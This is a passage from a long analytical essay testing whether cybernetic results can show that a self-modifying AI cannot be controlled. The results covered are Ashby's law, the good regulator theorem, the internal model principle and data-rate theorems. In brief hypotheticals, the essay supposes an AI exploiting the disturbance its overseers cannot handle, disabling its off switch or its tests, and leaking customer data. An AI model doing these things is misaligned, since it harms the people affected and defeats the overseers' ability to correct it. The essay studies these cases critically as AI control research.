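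Ashby's general term for such patterns is constraint. If disturbances depend on one another, a first estimate of their variety may be too high, and finding the dependence can show that a task that looked impossible is possible. He thought this was the only way to make regulation possible when the regulator's capacity was fixed and nobody would lower the standard. The title of a later paper, *Variety, Constraint, and the Law of Requisite Variety* (1968), pairs constraint with the law.

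Several regulators can also share the work. If each of ten rooms may or may not be too cold, there are 1,024 possible patterns across the building. Ten thermostats with two settings each can together produce 1,024 patterns of heating, though each thermostat deals with only two cases. This works when the rooms have little effect on one another. If heating one room cooled the next, the thermostats would disturb each other. Ashby observed that much of the living world is loosely coupled, with the cattle in a herd affecting one another much less than the limbs of a single cow do.

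Finally, a regulator may only have to work at a coarse scale. If we divide the clock's dial into three arcs of four positions and ignore where the hand lies within an arc, there are three disturbances, three responses and one outcome. The differences within each arc still exist. Ignoring them is reasonable if they stay small, but Ellen's point is that in chaotic systems some of them grow.

### What a system can do and what it will do

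Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. For example, a boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that stops it from running at full power. They hold that the law applies to effective variety. The entropy form of the law supports this view, since only responses that vary with the disturbance reduce the uncertainty of the outcome.

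The distinction weakens the common argument that a more intelligent AI will have more ways to correct its own effects. Such an AI will have more intrinsic variety, but it may not use it to regulate the outcomes people care about. An AI that could detect and repair damage to a river will not repair the damage if its decision procedure gives it no weight.

Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment. A delivery company that lets its drivers choose their own routes can cope better with a closed road, but it also gives them more chances to act against its interests. Rules that prevent this reduce the drivers' effective variety. Yampolskiy's dilemma about restricting an AI is an extreme version of this trade-off, and here too, how much ability is lost depends on which responses the restriction removes.

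### When the regulated system changes itself

Self-modification can change both the number of disturbances and the number of responses. Suppose an agent that runs an online shop writes itself a tool for editing the customer database. It can now delete the wrong account or charge the wrong price, which are new disturbances. It can also restore a deleted account or block a suspicious edit, which are new responses. If the clock grew from 12 positions to 24 and its regulator went from three useful turns to six, the minimum would still be four outcomes. If the regulator kept only three turns, the minimum would rise to eight. The law can be used to calculate the minimum in each case, but not to predict which case is more likely.

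Some responses also break the rule against repeats. Restoring the previous version of a program produces the same code whatever the faulty edit was, so every outcome in that column of the table is the same. This one response can correct a million different edits, provided that the agent or someone else notices the fault and a sound copy still exists. But it reverses only changes inside the machine. If the shop's agent has already emailed every customer's address to a stranger, the stranger will still have the addresses after the old code is restored.

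A change can also damage the regulator. An edit that disables the agent's tests leaves the regulator's intrinsic variety almost intact but may reduce its effective variety to a single response, doing nothing. More variety can also affect the goals. Chin and colleagues observe that when people or organisations become able to do more, they often start to want things that once seemed out of reach. If an AI's goals shifted in this way, its controller might regulate very well towards an outcome that people wouldn't accept.

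Ashby's table lists the possible disturbances, the possible responses and the outcome of each combination, all of which stay fixed for one round of regulation. With a self-modifying AI, the table may be different in the next round. The law applies to each table separately and doesn't describe how one table leads to another, so it can't prove that the controller's position gets steadily worse.

### Whether the law limits human control

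On the LessWrong forum, one contributor wrote that the law suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems. Another asked how this followed from a result about dividing disturbances by responses, and guessed that the first contributor was treating people as the regulator and the AI as the disturbance, with a more capable AI having more moves. The first contributor replied that he meant the version about communication channels. In his view, the AIs in a world full of advanced AIs would disturb people's thinking, and people would need a correction channel with enough capacity to protect it.

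Capability is different from variety, so the guess is wrong to equate them. In any given position, a chess program that beats every human has exactly the same legal moves as a beginner. The program is better at choosing among them, but the law concerns only the number of moves available, not how well a player chooses. People also don't always need a separate response to each thing an AI might do. A working off switch shuts down the machine from a huge number of different states. It may fail because the AI has disabled it or because the damage is already done, but neither failure is a shortage of human variety.

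The version about channels is stronger because people do read and decide slowly. Another post on the forum imagines a team overseeing an AI that reports honestly, spots every potential problem and asks the team whenever it is unsure. If the number of distinct problems keeps growing, the team eventually can't keep up, even though the AI wants people to stay in control. The author also considers how this might be avoided. People might enhance their own thinking, the number of decisions that need them might level off, or they might need to convey only a finite amount of information about what they want, after which monitoring could stop. He thinks it would take extreme luck for the number of important decisions to stay constant, but that is a forecast about AI systems, and the law provides no evidence for or against it.

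A regulator with few responses can still do well if the disturbances it can't handle are rare and occur by chance. But an AI that worked against its overseers, and knew which disturbance they couldn't handle, would choose that one. Their average performance over all disturbances would then no longer be informative.

### Counting both sides in the same units

The fourth step of the case against an internal controller is the claim that the AI's interactions with the world take more distinct forms than its controller has responses. The law compares numbers of states, so counting the controller's components doesn't show whether this claim is true. Ellen's claims about exponential growth and the inequality of monitoring together suggest that the controller has no hope of keeping up, but only by comparing a million interactions with a few dozen monitoring parts.

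Twenty components form 1,048,555 groups of two or more. But twenty components that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 joint states, so the controller's capacity grows exponentially too. The groups aren't independent, because what happens among twenty on-off parts depends on the states of those parts and on their surroundings. The parts themselves can therefore contribute at most 20 bits at any one moment, and a proponent couldn't reach 2 to the power of about a million combinations by counting each group as separately active or inactive. Counting whole histories multiplies the possible disturbances, but it also multiplies the controller's possible sequences of responses, as with the water bath.

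The world has far more states than any controller inside it, so if every microscopic difference counts, the disturbances vastly outnumber the controller's responses. Ashby accepted a milder form of this point. He expected the law to be the dominant constraint when a regulator is much smaller than the system it faces, and he noted that rearranging the regulator internally could not get round the limit. But he attributed the difficulty to the variety of the disturbances, not to the size of the system. A larger system usually brings more varied disturbances because its parts start in uncertain states and receive inputs of their own.

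If someone counts the disturbances molecule by molecule, they have to count the acceptable outcomes in the same way. An office at 20 °C covers a vast number of arrangements of air molecules, and nearly all of them are equally comfortable. In bits, the test for failure is whether

variety of the goal set < variety of disturbances − variety of responses − K.

At the microscopic scale, both sides are enormous, and knowing that the world is far bigger than the controller doesn't reveal which is larger.

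### Unmonitored harm and a narrow goal set

The best case for applying the law to AI rests on what a regulator can detect, not on a huge number of possible disturbances. A regulator that can't tell two disturbances apart has to respond to both in the same way. If that response leads to different outcomes, giving the regulator more responses won't remove the difference. A thermostat with a million settings does nothing about carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. This disturbance has only one bit of variety, leak or no leak, but it can kill everyone in the building. An AI that keeps changing itself and its surroundings could keep creating dangers like this that no sensor detects.

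The goal set also looks narrow. People need breathable air, clean water, food and a tolerable temperature all at once, and having most of these isn't enough. Ashby made a related point about time. Someone who buys three lottery tickets is happy to win on one, but a person who faces three threats to life has to survive all three.

A narrow range of survivable outcomes doesn't by itself require much variety, though. Suppose that each disturbance would lead to a different outcome if the regulator did nothing, and that people could survive only one outcome in a trillion. The law then requires at least a trillion possible responses, which is about 40 bits, or five characters of ordinary computer text. The requirement can be much larger if survival depends on many separate conditions. If a billion places each needed their own yes-or-no correction, the controller would need a billion bits, or 125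 megabytes, for each round. Computers routinely handle that much data, but detecting what is wrong in each place and acting there in time would be much harder. The proponents' case therefore depends more on unmonitored channels than on a shortage of possible responses.

Critics can reply that a controller doesn't need a sensor for every cause. A carbon monoxide alarm detects the gas whether it comes from the boiler, a blocked chimney or a car in the garage. There are far fewer conditions that people depend on than ways of disrupting them, so a controller could watch the conditions directly. This is error control, which fails when the harm gives no early sign or spreads faster than the response. It also requires knowing all the conditions.

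To apply the law to a real AI, researchers would first have to define a set of outcomes that covers everything relevant to human survival and decide which are acceptable. They would then have to estimate how many distinct disturbances occur over a chosen period, including those caused by the AI's changes to itself, and how many of these the environment absorbs. They would have to count only the responses that the controller would actually make and that depend on disturbances it can detect. They should also count people and separate machines that correct harm when asking whether the world stays safe, but not when asking whether the AI could keep it safe alone.

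Ellen supplies none of these quantities, and they may be impossible to obtain for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Chin and colleagues point out that the relevant varieties often aren't fully known in advance, and that a social system with enough variety today may not have enough tomorrow. Because of that uncertainty, the proponents can't calculate a shortfall, and a designer can't use the law to certify that a controller has enough variety.

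## What the good regulator theorem proves

The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve with the responses it has. The good regulator theorem is about how those responses should depend on the system. According to the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy inferred that people could control a superintelligent AI only by modelling it. The paper's one-page proof establishes a much narrower result than the title suggests.

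### The setting and the proof

The theorem has three variables: the state of the system (S), the regulator's response (R) and the outcome (Z). S covers only what lies outside the regulator. If the regulator is an airport's control tower, S includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. The theorem assumes that each state has a fixed probability, that the regulator receives the exact state as input, and that S and R together determine Z. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if no other rule gives the outcomes lower entropy.

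Suppose that an office has a heater and a window, and that a cold night, a mild day and a mild day with a crowd in the room are equally likely. Each response leads to a definite temperature:

| State of the system | Turn on heater | Do nothing | Open window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night | 20 °C | 14 °C | 8 °C |
| Mild day | 26 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Crowded room | 32 °C | 26 °C | 20 °C |

The proof starts with the lemma that if an optimal regulator might give either of two responses to the same state, both responses lead to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator keeps the office at 20 °C on mild days and when the room is crowded, but on cold nights tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on the heater. The office is at 20 °C with probability 5/6 and at 14 °C with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. The entropy would fall to 0.41 bits if the regulator used the heater on three cold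 nights out of four, and to 0 bits if it used the heater on all of them.

The general proof makes the same adjustment. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂, and that their overall probabilities are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ at least as large as p₂. Now move a small probability δ from the response that leads to z₂ to the response that leads to z₁. Nothing else changes, and the entropy changes at the rate

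dH/dδ = log₂[(p₂ − δ)/(p₁ + δ)].

This is negative because p₂ − δ is smaller than p₁ + δ. The adjusted regulator has lower entropy, so the original wasn't optimal.

The lemma still allows randomness where it doesn't affect the outcome. On a mild day, doing nothing and opening the window both give 20 °C, so a regulator that chooses between them at random is optimal. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. They keep one of the permitted responses for each state and drop the others, which changes no outcome. The theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function h from the system's states to responses, R = h(S).

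They shortened the proof by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Alfred Harwood argues in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that this assumption is unnecessary. The adjustment above confirms this, since it applies to each optimal regulator separately.

### From a function to a "model"

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". In their abstract they use a stronger word, "isomorphic", which normally implies a one-to-one match. But in the office, one of the simplest optimal regulators turns on the heater on cold nights and opens the window both on mild days and when the room is crowded, so its responses don't distinguish those two states. Conant and Ashby survey several definitions of isomorphism and concede that an author could make almost any claim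 hold by adjusting the definition. They then settle on one that allows h to merge states.

*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) still uses the stronger reading. It describes good regulators as having a one-to-one relationship with the system and says that a regulator must have as many states as the system. The office regulator that merges two states is a counterexample to both claims if they are meant to follow from the 1970 proof.

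In an extreme case, h is constant. Suppose a program restores a configuration file from a protected backup every minute without checking whether anything is wrong. The restored file is always the same, whether the damage came from a typo, a virus or a failing disk. The entropy of the outcome is 0 bits and the program is deterministic, so it meets both of the theorem's conditions. Yet its response carries no information about the system. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a good regulator can be a constant function, and he doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model.

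In a self-modifying AI, a program like this could reverse faulty edits that nobody had noticed or understood. It would also reverse good edits, so it suits only the parts that should never change, such as the stored tests.

"Simplest" also has a narrow meaning in the proof, which is only that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness. A single switch and a million-line program count as equally simple if both respond deterministically.

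### What the impossibility argument has to add

Because h can assign the same response to many system states, the theorem sets no minimum size for a model. A system with a billion states might need only three different responses. Anyone who claims that a controller must be as complex as the AI around it would have to show that the AI needs as many different responses as it has states, which again requires filling in Ashby's table.

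The theorem also covers only optimal regulators. If the people in the office accept anything from 14 to 26 °C, a regulator that does nothing succeeds in all three states. Its outcomes have an entropy of 1.585 bits, far from the minimum of 0, and it does not respond to the weather. Conant and Ashby's proof does not use a goal set. An AI that only has to keep the world within the conditions humans need is closer to the office example than to a regulator that must minimize entropy.

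The theorem also does not imply that good regulation is impossible. Any finite table has at least one optimal regulator, even if every outcome in the table is disastrous, because "optimal" means only that no other rule does better. The theorem describes the form of the best regulator but not how well it performs. An impossibility argument therefore needs further premises: that only an optimal controller would be safe, that its function h must distinguish more states than the controller can store or detect, and that no coarser rule would keep the outcome acceptable.

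In the good regulator theorem, S is everything in the system except the regulator, so the proof doesn't require an internal controller to model itself. Whether an AI can predict its own changes is a separate problem.

### Wentworth's and Harwood's repairs

The mathematical physicist John Baez published a critique of the theorem in 2016, and spent much of it trying to work out what the theorem claims. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) cites his critique for the complaints that the original paper defines "model" and "good" loosely and that its proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim.

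John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen in mathematics. He noticed that they begin with a regulator that receives information about disturbances but prove their result for one that knows the exact state of the system. A regulator that copied the state to its output would count as a model by their definition, however complicated the system was.

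Wentworth repairs this in stages. He first gives the regulator an observation X in place of the state S. If X contains enough information to work out S, the original proof still holds. If it doesn't, the regulator can only estimate how likely each state is. Wentworth shows that the simplest regulator that maximises expected utility then responds identically to any two observations that imply the same probabilities. For example, two weather forecasts with different wording but the same chance of frost should lead to the same heating decision.

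He was unsure whether this also held for minimum entropy. Expected utility adds up across observations, so a regulator can choose the best response to each one separately. Entropy doesn't, because even if each observation leads to a perfectly predictable outcome, the overall outcome is uncertain when those outcomes differ. Harwood later gave a proof for minimum entropy that also allows randomness in the outcome. He stresses that these results concern behaviour, so they show which observations should lead to the same response but don't show that the regulator calculates any probabilities internally.

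Wentworth's final version shows that, under extra conditions, a regulator has to store a model. For example, a caretaker might read the weather forecast in the evening and leave a note for a colleague, who never sees the forecast but learns the day's tasks the next morning. If the only possible task is deciding whether to heat the office, the note can be a single "yes" or "no". If the tasks might range from ordering road salt to moving a concert outdoors, the note has to record how likely each relevant kind of weather is. Wentworth proves that the shortest note that allows the best decision on every task is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states, here the weather, given the forecast.

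His proof requires the decisions to be optimal, the information to arrive in stages, and storage to be scarce enough that the regulator keeps only the minimum. The later information must also pose enough different problems that any two sets of probabilities would call for different decisions in at least one of them. A general AI with limited memory and many tasks comes closer to these conditions than a thermostat does. But the result determines the note's content only for the states included in S, and anyone applying it can define those states coarsely, so it doesn't require a record of every physical effect.

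### The thermostat objection

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's explanation, objected that an ordinary room thermostat measures Z, the temperature of the room, rather than S. In the theorem's diagram, influence runs from S to R and from both to Z, with no path from Z to R. Kennaway concluded that the theorem excludes every control system that senses the variable it controls, which in his view is all of them. Conant and Ashby did claim to cover error control, but in their version the regulator still gets its information from S.

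Harwood replied that a loop can be unrolled in time. The temperature at noon affects the thermostat's response, which affects the temperature at 12:01, and so on, so each minute has its own copy of the diagram. Kennaway answered that a thermostat operates in continuous time, and that the unrolled diagram still has no arrow from the new disturbance to the response. Another commenter argued that short time steps work well enough when there is a delay between an action and its measurable effect.

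Kennaway is right about the 1970 theorem. Its proof requires perfect information, and the thermostat has no information about a door that someone is about to open. The versions for imperfect knowledge fit better, since the latest temperature reading can be the observation X, and S can include both that temperature and the next disturbance. But their proofs treat each time step on its own, so they don't account for the fact that the best response for the next minute may lead to a worse temperature an hour later.

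In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) model an agent and its environment as two machines in a closed loop, exchanging actions and sensor readings in discrete steps. They choose a set of joint states to count as good. The agent is a good regulator if this set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the pair never leaves once in it.

An observer can then assign beliefs to the agent. For each internal state, the agent's "belief" is the list of environment states that can accompany that state within the collection. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after an action and a sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that the old list and the reading still allow. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense. The theorem holds even if the agent can't observe its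 whole environment, and whether it regulates itself or its surroundings.

The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can credit it with the belief that the environment is somewhere in the safe collection, but this belief never changes and explains nothing about how the doorstop works. By contrast, a detective who eliminates suspects as evidence comes in has a model that changes and helps explain what the detective does. Virgo and colleagues regard the models as interpretations that an observer chooses, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Their result also assumes an agent that keeps the pair inside the good set forever. The dispute about self-modifying AI is over whether any such collection of states exists.

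### Modelling a class of disturbances

In the same exchange, Kennaway argued that precise temperature control needs only a PID controller, which responds to the size of the error, its total over time and its rate of change. He saw no model in such a controller. Control theorists would say that the running total, called the integral term, is a model of the disturbance, though not of the room.

Take an office with a heater of adjustable power, and let x be the difference between the indoor temperature and 20 °C. Suppose that the office loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference from the outdoor temperature, and that

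dx/dt = −0.25x − d + u,

where time is in hours, u is the heating and d is the effect of the cold outside. At a constant 8 °C outdoors, d is 0.25 × (20 − 8) = 3 °C per hour. A controller that responds only to the present error, with u = −1.25x, lets the room settle at x = −2, or 18 °C. Stronger responses shrink the error without removing it, because the heater runs only when there is an error.

Now add a stored quantity z:

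u = −1.25x + z, and dz/dt = −0.5x.

While the room is too cold, z keeps growing. The system can come to rest only when z stops changing, which requires x to be exactly 0. At that point, z is 3 and cancels the effect of the cold. If the outdoor temperature drops to 0 °C and stays there, d becomes 5, z climbs to 5 and the room returns to 20 °C. The controller has no outdoor thermometer and no description of the walls. It succeeds because z can match any constant disturbance.

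Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalised this in the 1970s as the internal model principle. Wonham (2018) describes how it extends PID control from constant signals to those produced by any linear "exosystem", a separate system that generates the references and disturbances. To cancel every signal in a given class exactly, the controller has to contain a copy of the process that generates those signals. For a temperature that rises and falls in a regular daily wave, that copy is an oscillator with a 24-hour period. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) also states the central claim in terms of a class of external inputs and the system that causes them.

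The principle is a better guide to engineering than the 1970 theorem, and it shows that a small model can be enough. One stored number handles every constant level of cold, within the heater's power. But as Ruffini explains, the classical proof is for linear systems whose rules don't change with time. It also requires the error to fall to zero in the long run, even if the system differs slightly from the designer's description. Nonlinear versions need further conditions and often hold only near a chosen operating point. An on-off thermostat has no integrator and never removes the error completely, but it keeps the office comfortable.

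### How much a regulator shares with its world

Ruffini measures regulation by how much simpler it makes the output. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The temperature record of a room that stays at 20 °C has a lower K than that of an unheated room that follows the weather. The regulator's benefit, Δ, is the complexity of the output with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. The regulator contains a model of the world to the extent that knowing the regulator's program shortens the description of the world. Ruffini calls this saving the mutual information, M.

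He assigns higher prior probability to shorter programs and proves that the probability of a particular world and regulator, given the regulated output, is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the pair. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this upper limit. With a gap of 30 bits, a pair that shares 10 bits has a limit about a million times lower than a pair that shares all 30. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it likely that the regulator carries information about the world.

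This doesn't rule out very small models. A regulator can't share more bits with the world than its program contains, give or take a constant. The program that restores a backup every minute is short, so it shares few bits with the world, even if it prevents an enormous amount of disorder. The formula makes such a regulator-world pair improbable in advance because complicated worlds are improbable under the prior, and the formula conditions only on the output with the regulator on. Someone who has also seen the disorder with the regulator off already knows that the world is complicated. K is also impossible to compute in general, so Ruffini recommends estimating the gap with a file compressor.

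### World models in general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a result about agents that can pursue a large set of simple goals, such as steering their environment into a desired state. If such an agent's performance falls short of the best possible by no more than a fixed bound, anyone who can question the agent could recover an approximate predictive model of the environment from its choices. For example, suppose the agent can succeed either if a heater starts on at least seven of ten attempts or if it starts on at most six, and must choose one of these goals in advance. A competent agent's choice suggests how reliable the heater is.

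Unlike the 1970 theorem, this result applies to agents that perform well enough without being optimal. The longer the tasks an agent can handle, the more accurate the model. If the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how much planning a goal needs, the model's error is at most proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the depth halves this limit. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

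The result supports Ellen's view that a general AI would have to model its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the model must be complete. It also doesn't apply to a controller with one fixed job, such as keeping a single set of conditions within limits. The original proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. That excludes irreversible events such as extinction, which are central to the argument about AI safety.

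A model extracted from an agent's choices may also have no recognisable counterpart inside the agent. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing a model of the game in any useful sense. They also consider the premises of the 1970 theorem highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. They look for a simple function that turns a network's internal activity into a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise counts a model as a world model even if it leaves out some aspects of the environment.

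### When the system keeps changing

Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are constant, but they briefly note that if the probabilities change slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which those probabilities are nearly constant. As the probabilities shift, the function h may have to change with them, so a changing system needs a time-varying model.

Suppose the office window jams, so the regulator can only turn on the heater or do nothing. It can no longer produce the same temperature in all three states. In winter, half of the cases are cold nights, a quarter are mild days and a quarter are crowded rooms. The regulator then minimises entropy by doing nothing on mild days, because this holds the office at 20 °C three-quarters of the time. In the conference season, half of the cases are crowded rooms, and cold nights and mild days are a quarter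 each. The best response on a mild day is now to turn on the heater, which matches the 26 °C of the crowded room. People might prefer 20 °C, but the theorem measures only how consistent the temperature is. A regulator that kept its winter rule would be working from an outdated model, which would still be of some use, but the entropy of the temperature would be 1 bit instead of 0.81.

The remark covers changes in the probabilities. When self-modification changes the table itself, as the jammed window did, the theorem applies to each new table separately, as Ashby's law does, and doesn't explain how a regulator finds the new rule. Harwood, asked about this, said that these theorems concern optimal behaviour, not how a regulator learns it. They therefore don't limit how fast a system can modify itself or guarantee that a controller will keep up.

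The equations for the heated office better illustrate what keeping up requires. The controller with the stored quantity z cancels any constant cold exactly. If the outdoor temperature falls steadily by 1 °C an hour, d grows by 0.25 every hour and the room settles half a degree below 20 °C. The error stays small even though the controller's model is wrong, since it can represent only constants. If the outdoor temperature falls faster and faster, the error grows without limit. A second integrator would remove the error from a steady fall and keep it bounded under steady acceleration, but the error would still grow without limit if the acceleration itself kept growing.

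The strongest case that proponents can make from these results is that a fixed controller inside an AI would be designed for certain kinds of fault, and the AI might later create kinds that the controller can't represent. Designers could respond by letting the controller learn, or by limiting how often and how far the AI may change, so that the controller has time to adjust before the next edit. To rule out both responses, Landry and Ellen would have to show that new kinds of dangerous fault must appear faster than any controller could learn to handle them.

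## How much information a feedback loop needs, and how soon

The case against an internal controller holds only if the AI's changes to itself cause harm faster than the controller can find and correct it. *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* describes the controller's task as using its own feedback loop to constrain an evolutionary one. Control theorists have calculated what a controller needs to keep up with systems simple enough to describe with an equation. Some of their results are limits that no controller can beat, while others prove that control works once the controller has enough information.

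### The error that feedback leaves behind

Conant showed in 1969 that error-controlled regulation can't reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. In Conant and Ashby's summary of his reasoning, an error-controlled system essentially conserves information about the disturbances through to the outcome.

Suppose a gust of wind pushes a drone one metre to the left or right every minute, with equal probability, and the drone's controller steers it back to its line just before the next gust. An hour's record of the drone's position after each gust contains 60 bits, one for the direction of each gust. With the controller switched off, the record would also contain 60 bits, but the drone would wander, and after 10,000 gusts it would typically be about 100 metres off its line. Feedback keeps the drone within a metre of its line without reducing the entropy of the record, which is all the control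 the drone needs in a corridor three metres wide but is useless in one a metre wide.

The office controller with a stored quantity completely removed the error from constant cold. This is consistent with Conant's result because constant cold brings new information only when it begins. An AI that keeps changing itself in new ways is more like the gusts, each of which brings new information, so an internal controller that relies on feedback alone will always leave some error. The size of that error depends on how far a disturbance can push the outcome before the controller responds, and Conant's result does not specify that size.

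### What one bit can do

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much feedback can add to open-loop control, which acts without looking at the system, like a heater on a timer. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, and C the state of the controller. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about X. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

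ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(closed) is the entropy that feedback removes and ΔH(open) is the most that open-loop control could remove. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

For example, suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off. The controller has to leave it off, but can only press a button that switches it between the two. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, so ΔH(open) is 0. A perfect sensor supplies 1 bit. The controller then presses the button only when the lamp is on, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up on 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has therefore removed 0.53 bits, which is again the limit.

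*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, proves the bound. After the controller takes its reading, the remaining uncertainty is H(X|C). Any action it then takes is open-loop and removes at most ΔH(open) of that uncertainty, so the final entropy is at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open). The bound follows because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information. It has the same form as the entropy version of Ashby's law, with ΔH(open) in place of K.

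If the lamp had a button that always turned it off, ΔH(open) would be 1 bit and the controller would need no sensor, like the program that restores a configuration file from a backup. Designers can use such resets, where they exist, to reduce the information an internal controller needs.

The bound also counts only information about the state that the controller has to regulate. An AI that runs a water supply could log terabytes a day about its own processors without gaining any information about a contaminated river. Living cells face a related limit. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites work showing that a cell's ability to control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules depends on how many signalling events it uses.

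### The data-rate theorem

Touchette and Lloyd's main result covers a single correction. The data-rate theorem is about a deviation that keeps growing while the controller tries to contain it. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved versions of it in the early 2000s. In the simplest case, the deviation x changes from one step to the next according to

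xₙ₊₁ = axₙ + zₙ − uₙ,

where a is the growth factor, z is a new disturbance and u is the controller's correction. The controller learns about x only through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. If a deviation grows by a factor of a at each step, a controller can keep it bounded when the channel carries more than log₂|a| bits per step, and no controller can do so when the channel carries fewer.

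Imagine a pole balanced on a moving cart. In a simplified model, its tilt grows eightfold every second unless the cart moves, so a is 8 and the threshold is log₂ 8 = 3 bits per second. Each second, the pole also receives a knock that tilts it by up to 0.1°. The sensor divides the range of possible tilts into M equal parts and reports which part contains the actual tilt, and the cart makes the correction that suits the middle of that part. If the worst possible tilt is C in one second, it is 8C/M + 0.1° in the next. The result depends on the number of different messages that the sensor can send:

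| Messages available | Bits per second | Worst possible tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | More than doubles every second |
| 8 | 3 | Grows by 0.1° every second |
| 9 | 3.17 | Settles at 0.9° |
| 16 | 4 | Settles at 0.2° |

Even with unlimited messages, the worst tilt would still be 0.1°, because a message about a knock reaches the controller only after the knock has happened. Conant described this residual error.

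Kostina, Peres and colleagues proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) that the smallest sufficient number of messages is one more than the whole-number part of a, which is nine for the pole. One of their arguments shows why too few messages must fail. After n seconds, differences in the starting tilt have grown by a factor of 8ⁿ, but a controller that receives one of M messages each second can have made at most Mⁿ different sequences of corrections. With four messages, the share of starting tilts that it can bring within any fixed range halves every second. The argument applies Ashby's comparison of the number of responses with the number of disturbances to a process in which differences keep growing.

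The same theorem guarantees success above the threshold, which is often low. Kostina and colleagues note that many realistic systems have growth factors between 1 and 2. For these, one bit per step is enough, so the controller can use a sensor with only two possible readings. A deviation with a growth factor below 1 shrinks on its own, so it stays bounded without any information.

When several deviations grow independently, their information requirements add up. Suppose a machine has a million variables, but only three deviations grow without correction, by factors of 2, 4 and 8 per step. The threshold is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits per step, whatever the other variables do. To prove that a controller must fall behind, Ellen would therefore have to show that the number or growth rates of independently growing deviations increase faster than the controller's useful information. His claim that the number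 of possible interactions grows exponentially doesn't show this. If a million separate harms each doubled every second, the controller would need more than a million bits per second. An ordinary internet connection can carry that much, but it could be impossible to place a sensor where it would detect each harm.

The theorem also assumes that the controller can make corrections of any size, but a real cart has a limited motor. If the motor can reduce the tilt by at most 7° per second, a pole that leans by more than 1° will fall however good the sensor is, because 8 times the tilt minus 7° is then more than the original tilt. An AI's controller could likewise receive plenty of information about a spreading harm but lack the means to stop it.

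### Unknown growth and unreliable channels

A proponent can object that nobody will know the growth factors of a self-modifying AI. The classical data-rate theorems assume that the controller always knows these factors perfectly, as Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain*. They studied a system whose growth factor varies at random, so the controller knows only the factor's probability distribution when it acts.

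With a perfect view of the current deviation, the controller can cancel the average growth, but it can't cancel the part that it doesn't know yet. The mean square of the deviation then changes at each step to

variance of the growth factor × previous mean square + variance of the new disturbance.

Rapid but predictable growth can be easier to control than slower, erratic growth. If the growth factor averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is 0.25. Three-quarters of the old mean square disappears at each step, and control succeeds. If the factor averages only 1 but has a standard deviation of 2, the variance is 4, and the mean square at least quadruples at each step even with an unlimited channel. Kostina and colleagues prove that when the variance is below 1, some fixed number of bits is enough for control, provided that extreme values are sufficiently rare.

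This result supports Landry and Ellen better than the count of interactions does, because self-modification could make an AI's effects grow erratically. But it assumes that the growth factor is drawn anew at each step, so the controller can't learn to predict it. It also depends on the length of a step, because growth has less time to vary between corrections when the controller measures and acts more often. And since a few very large deviations can dominate a mean square, a system that fails this test may still behave well most of the time.

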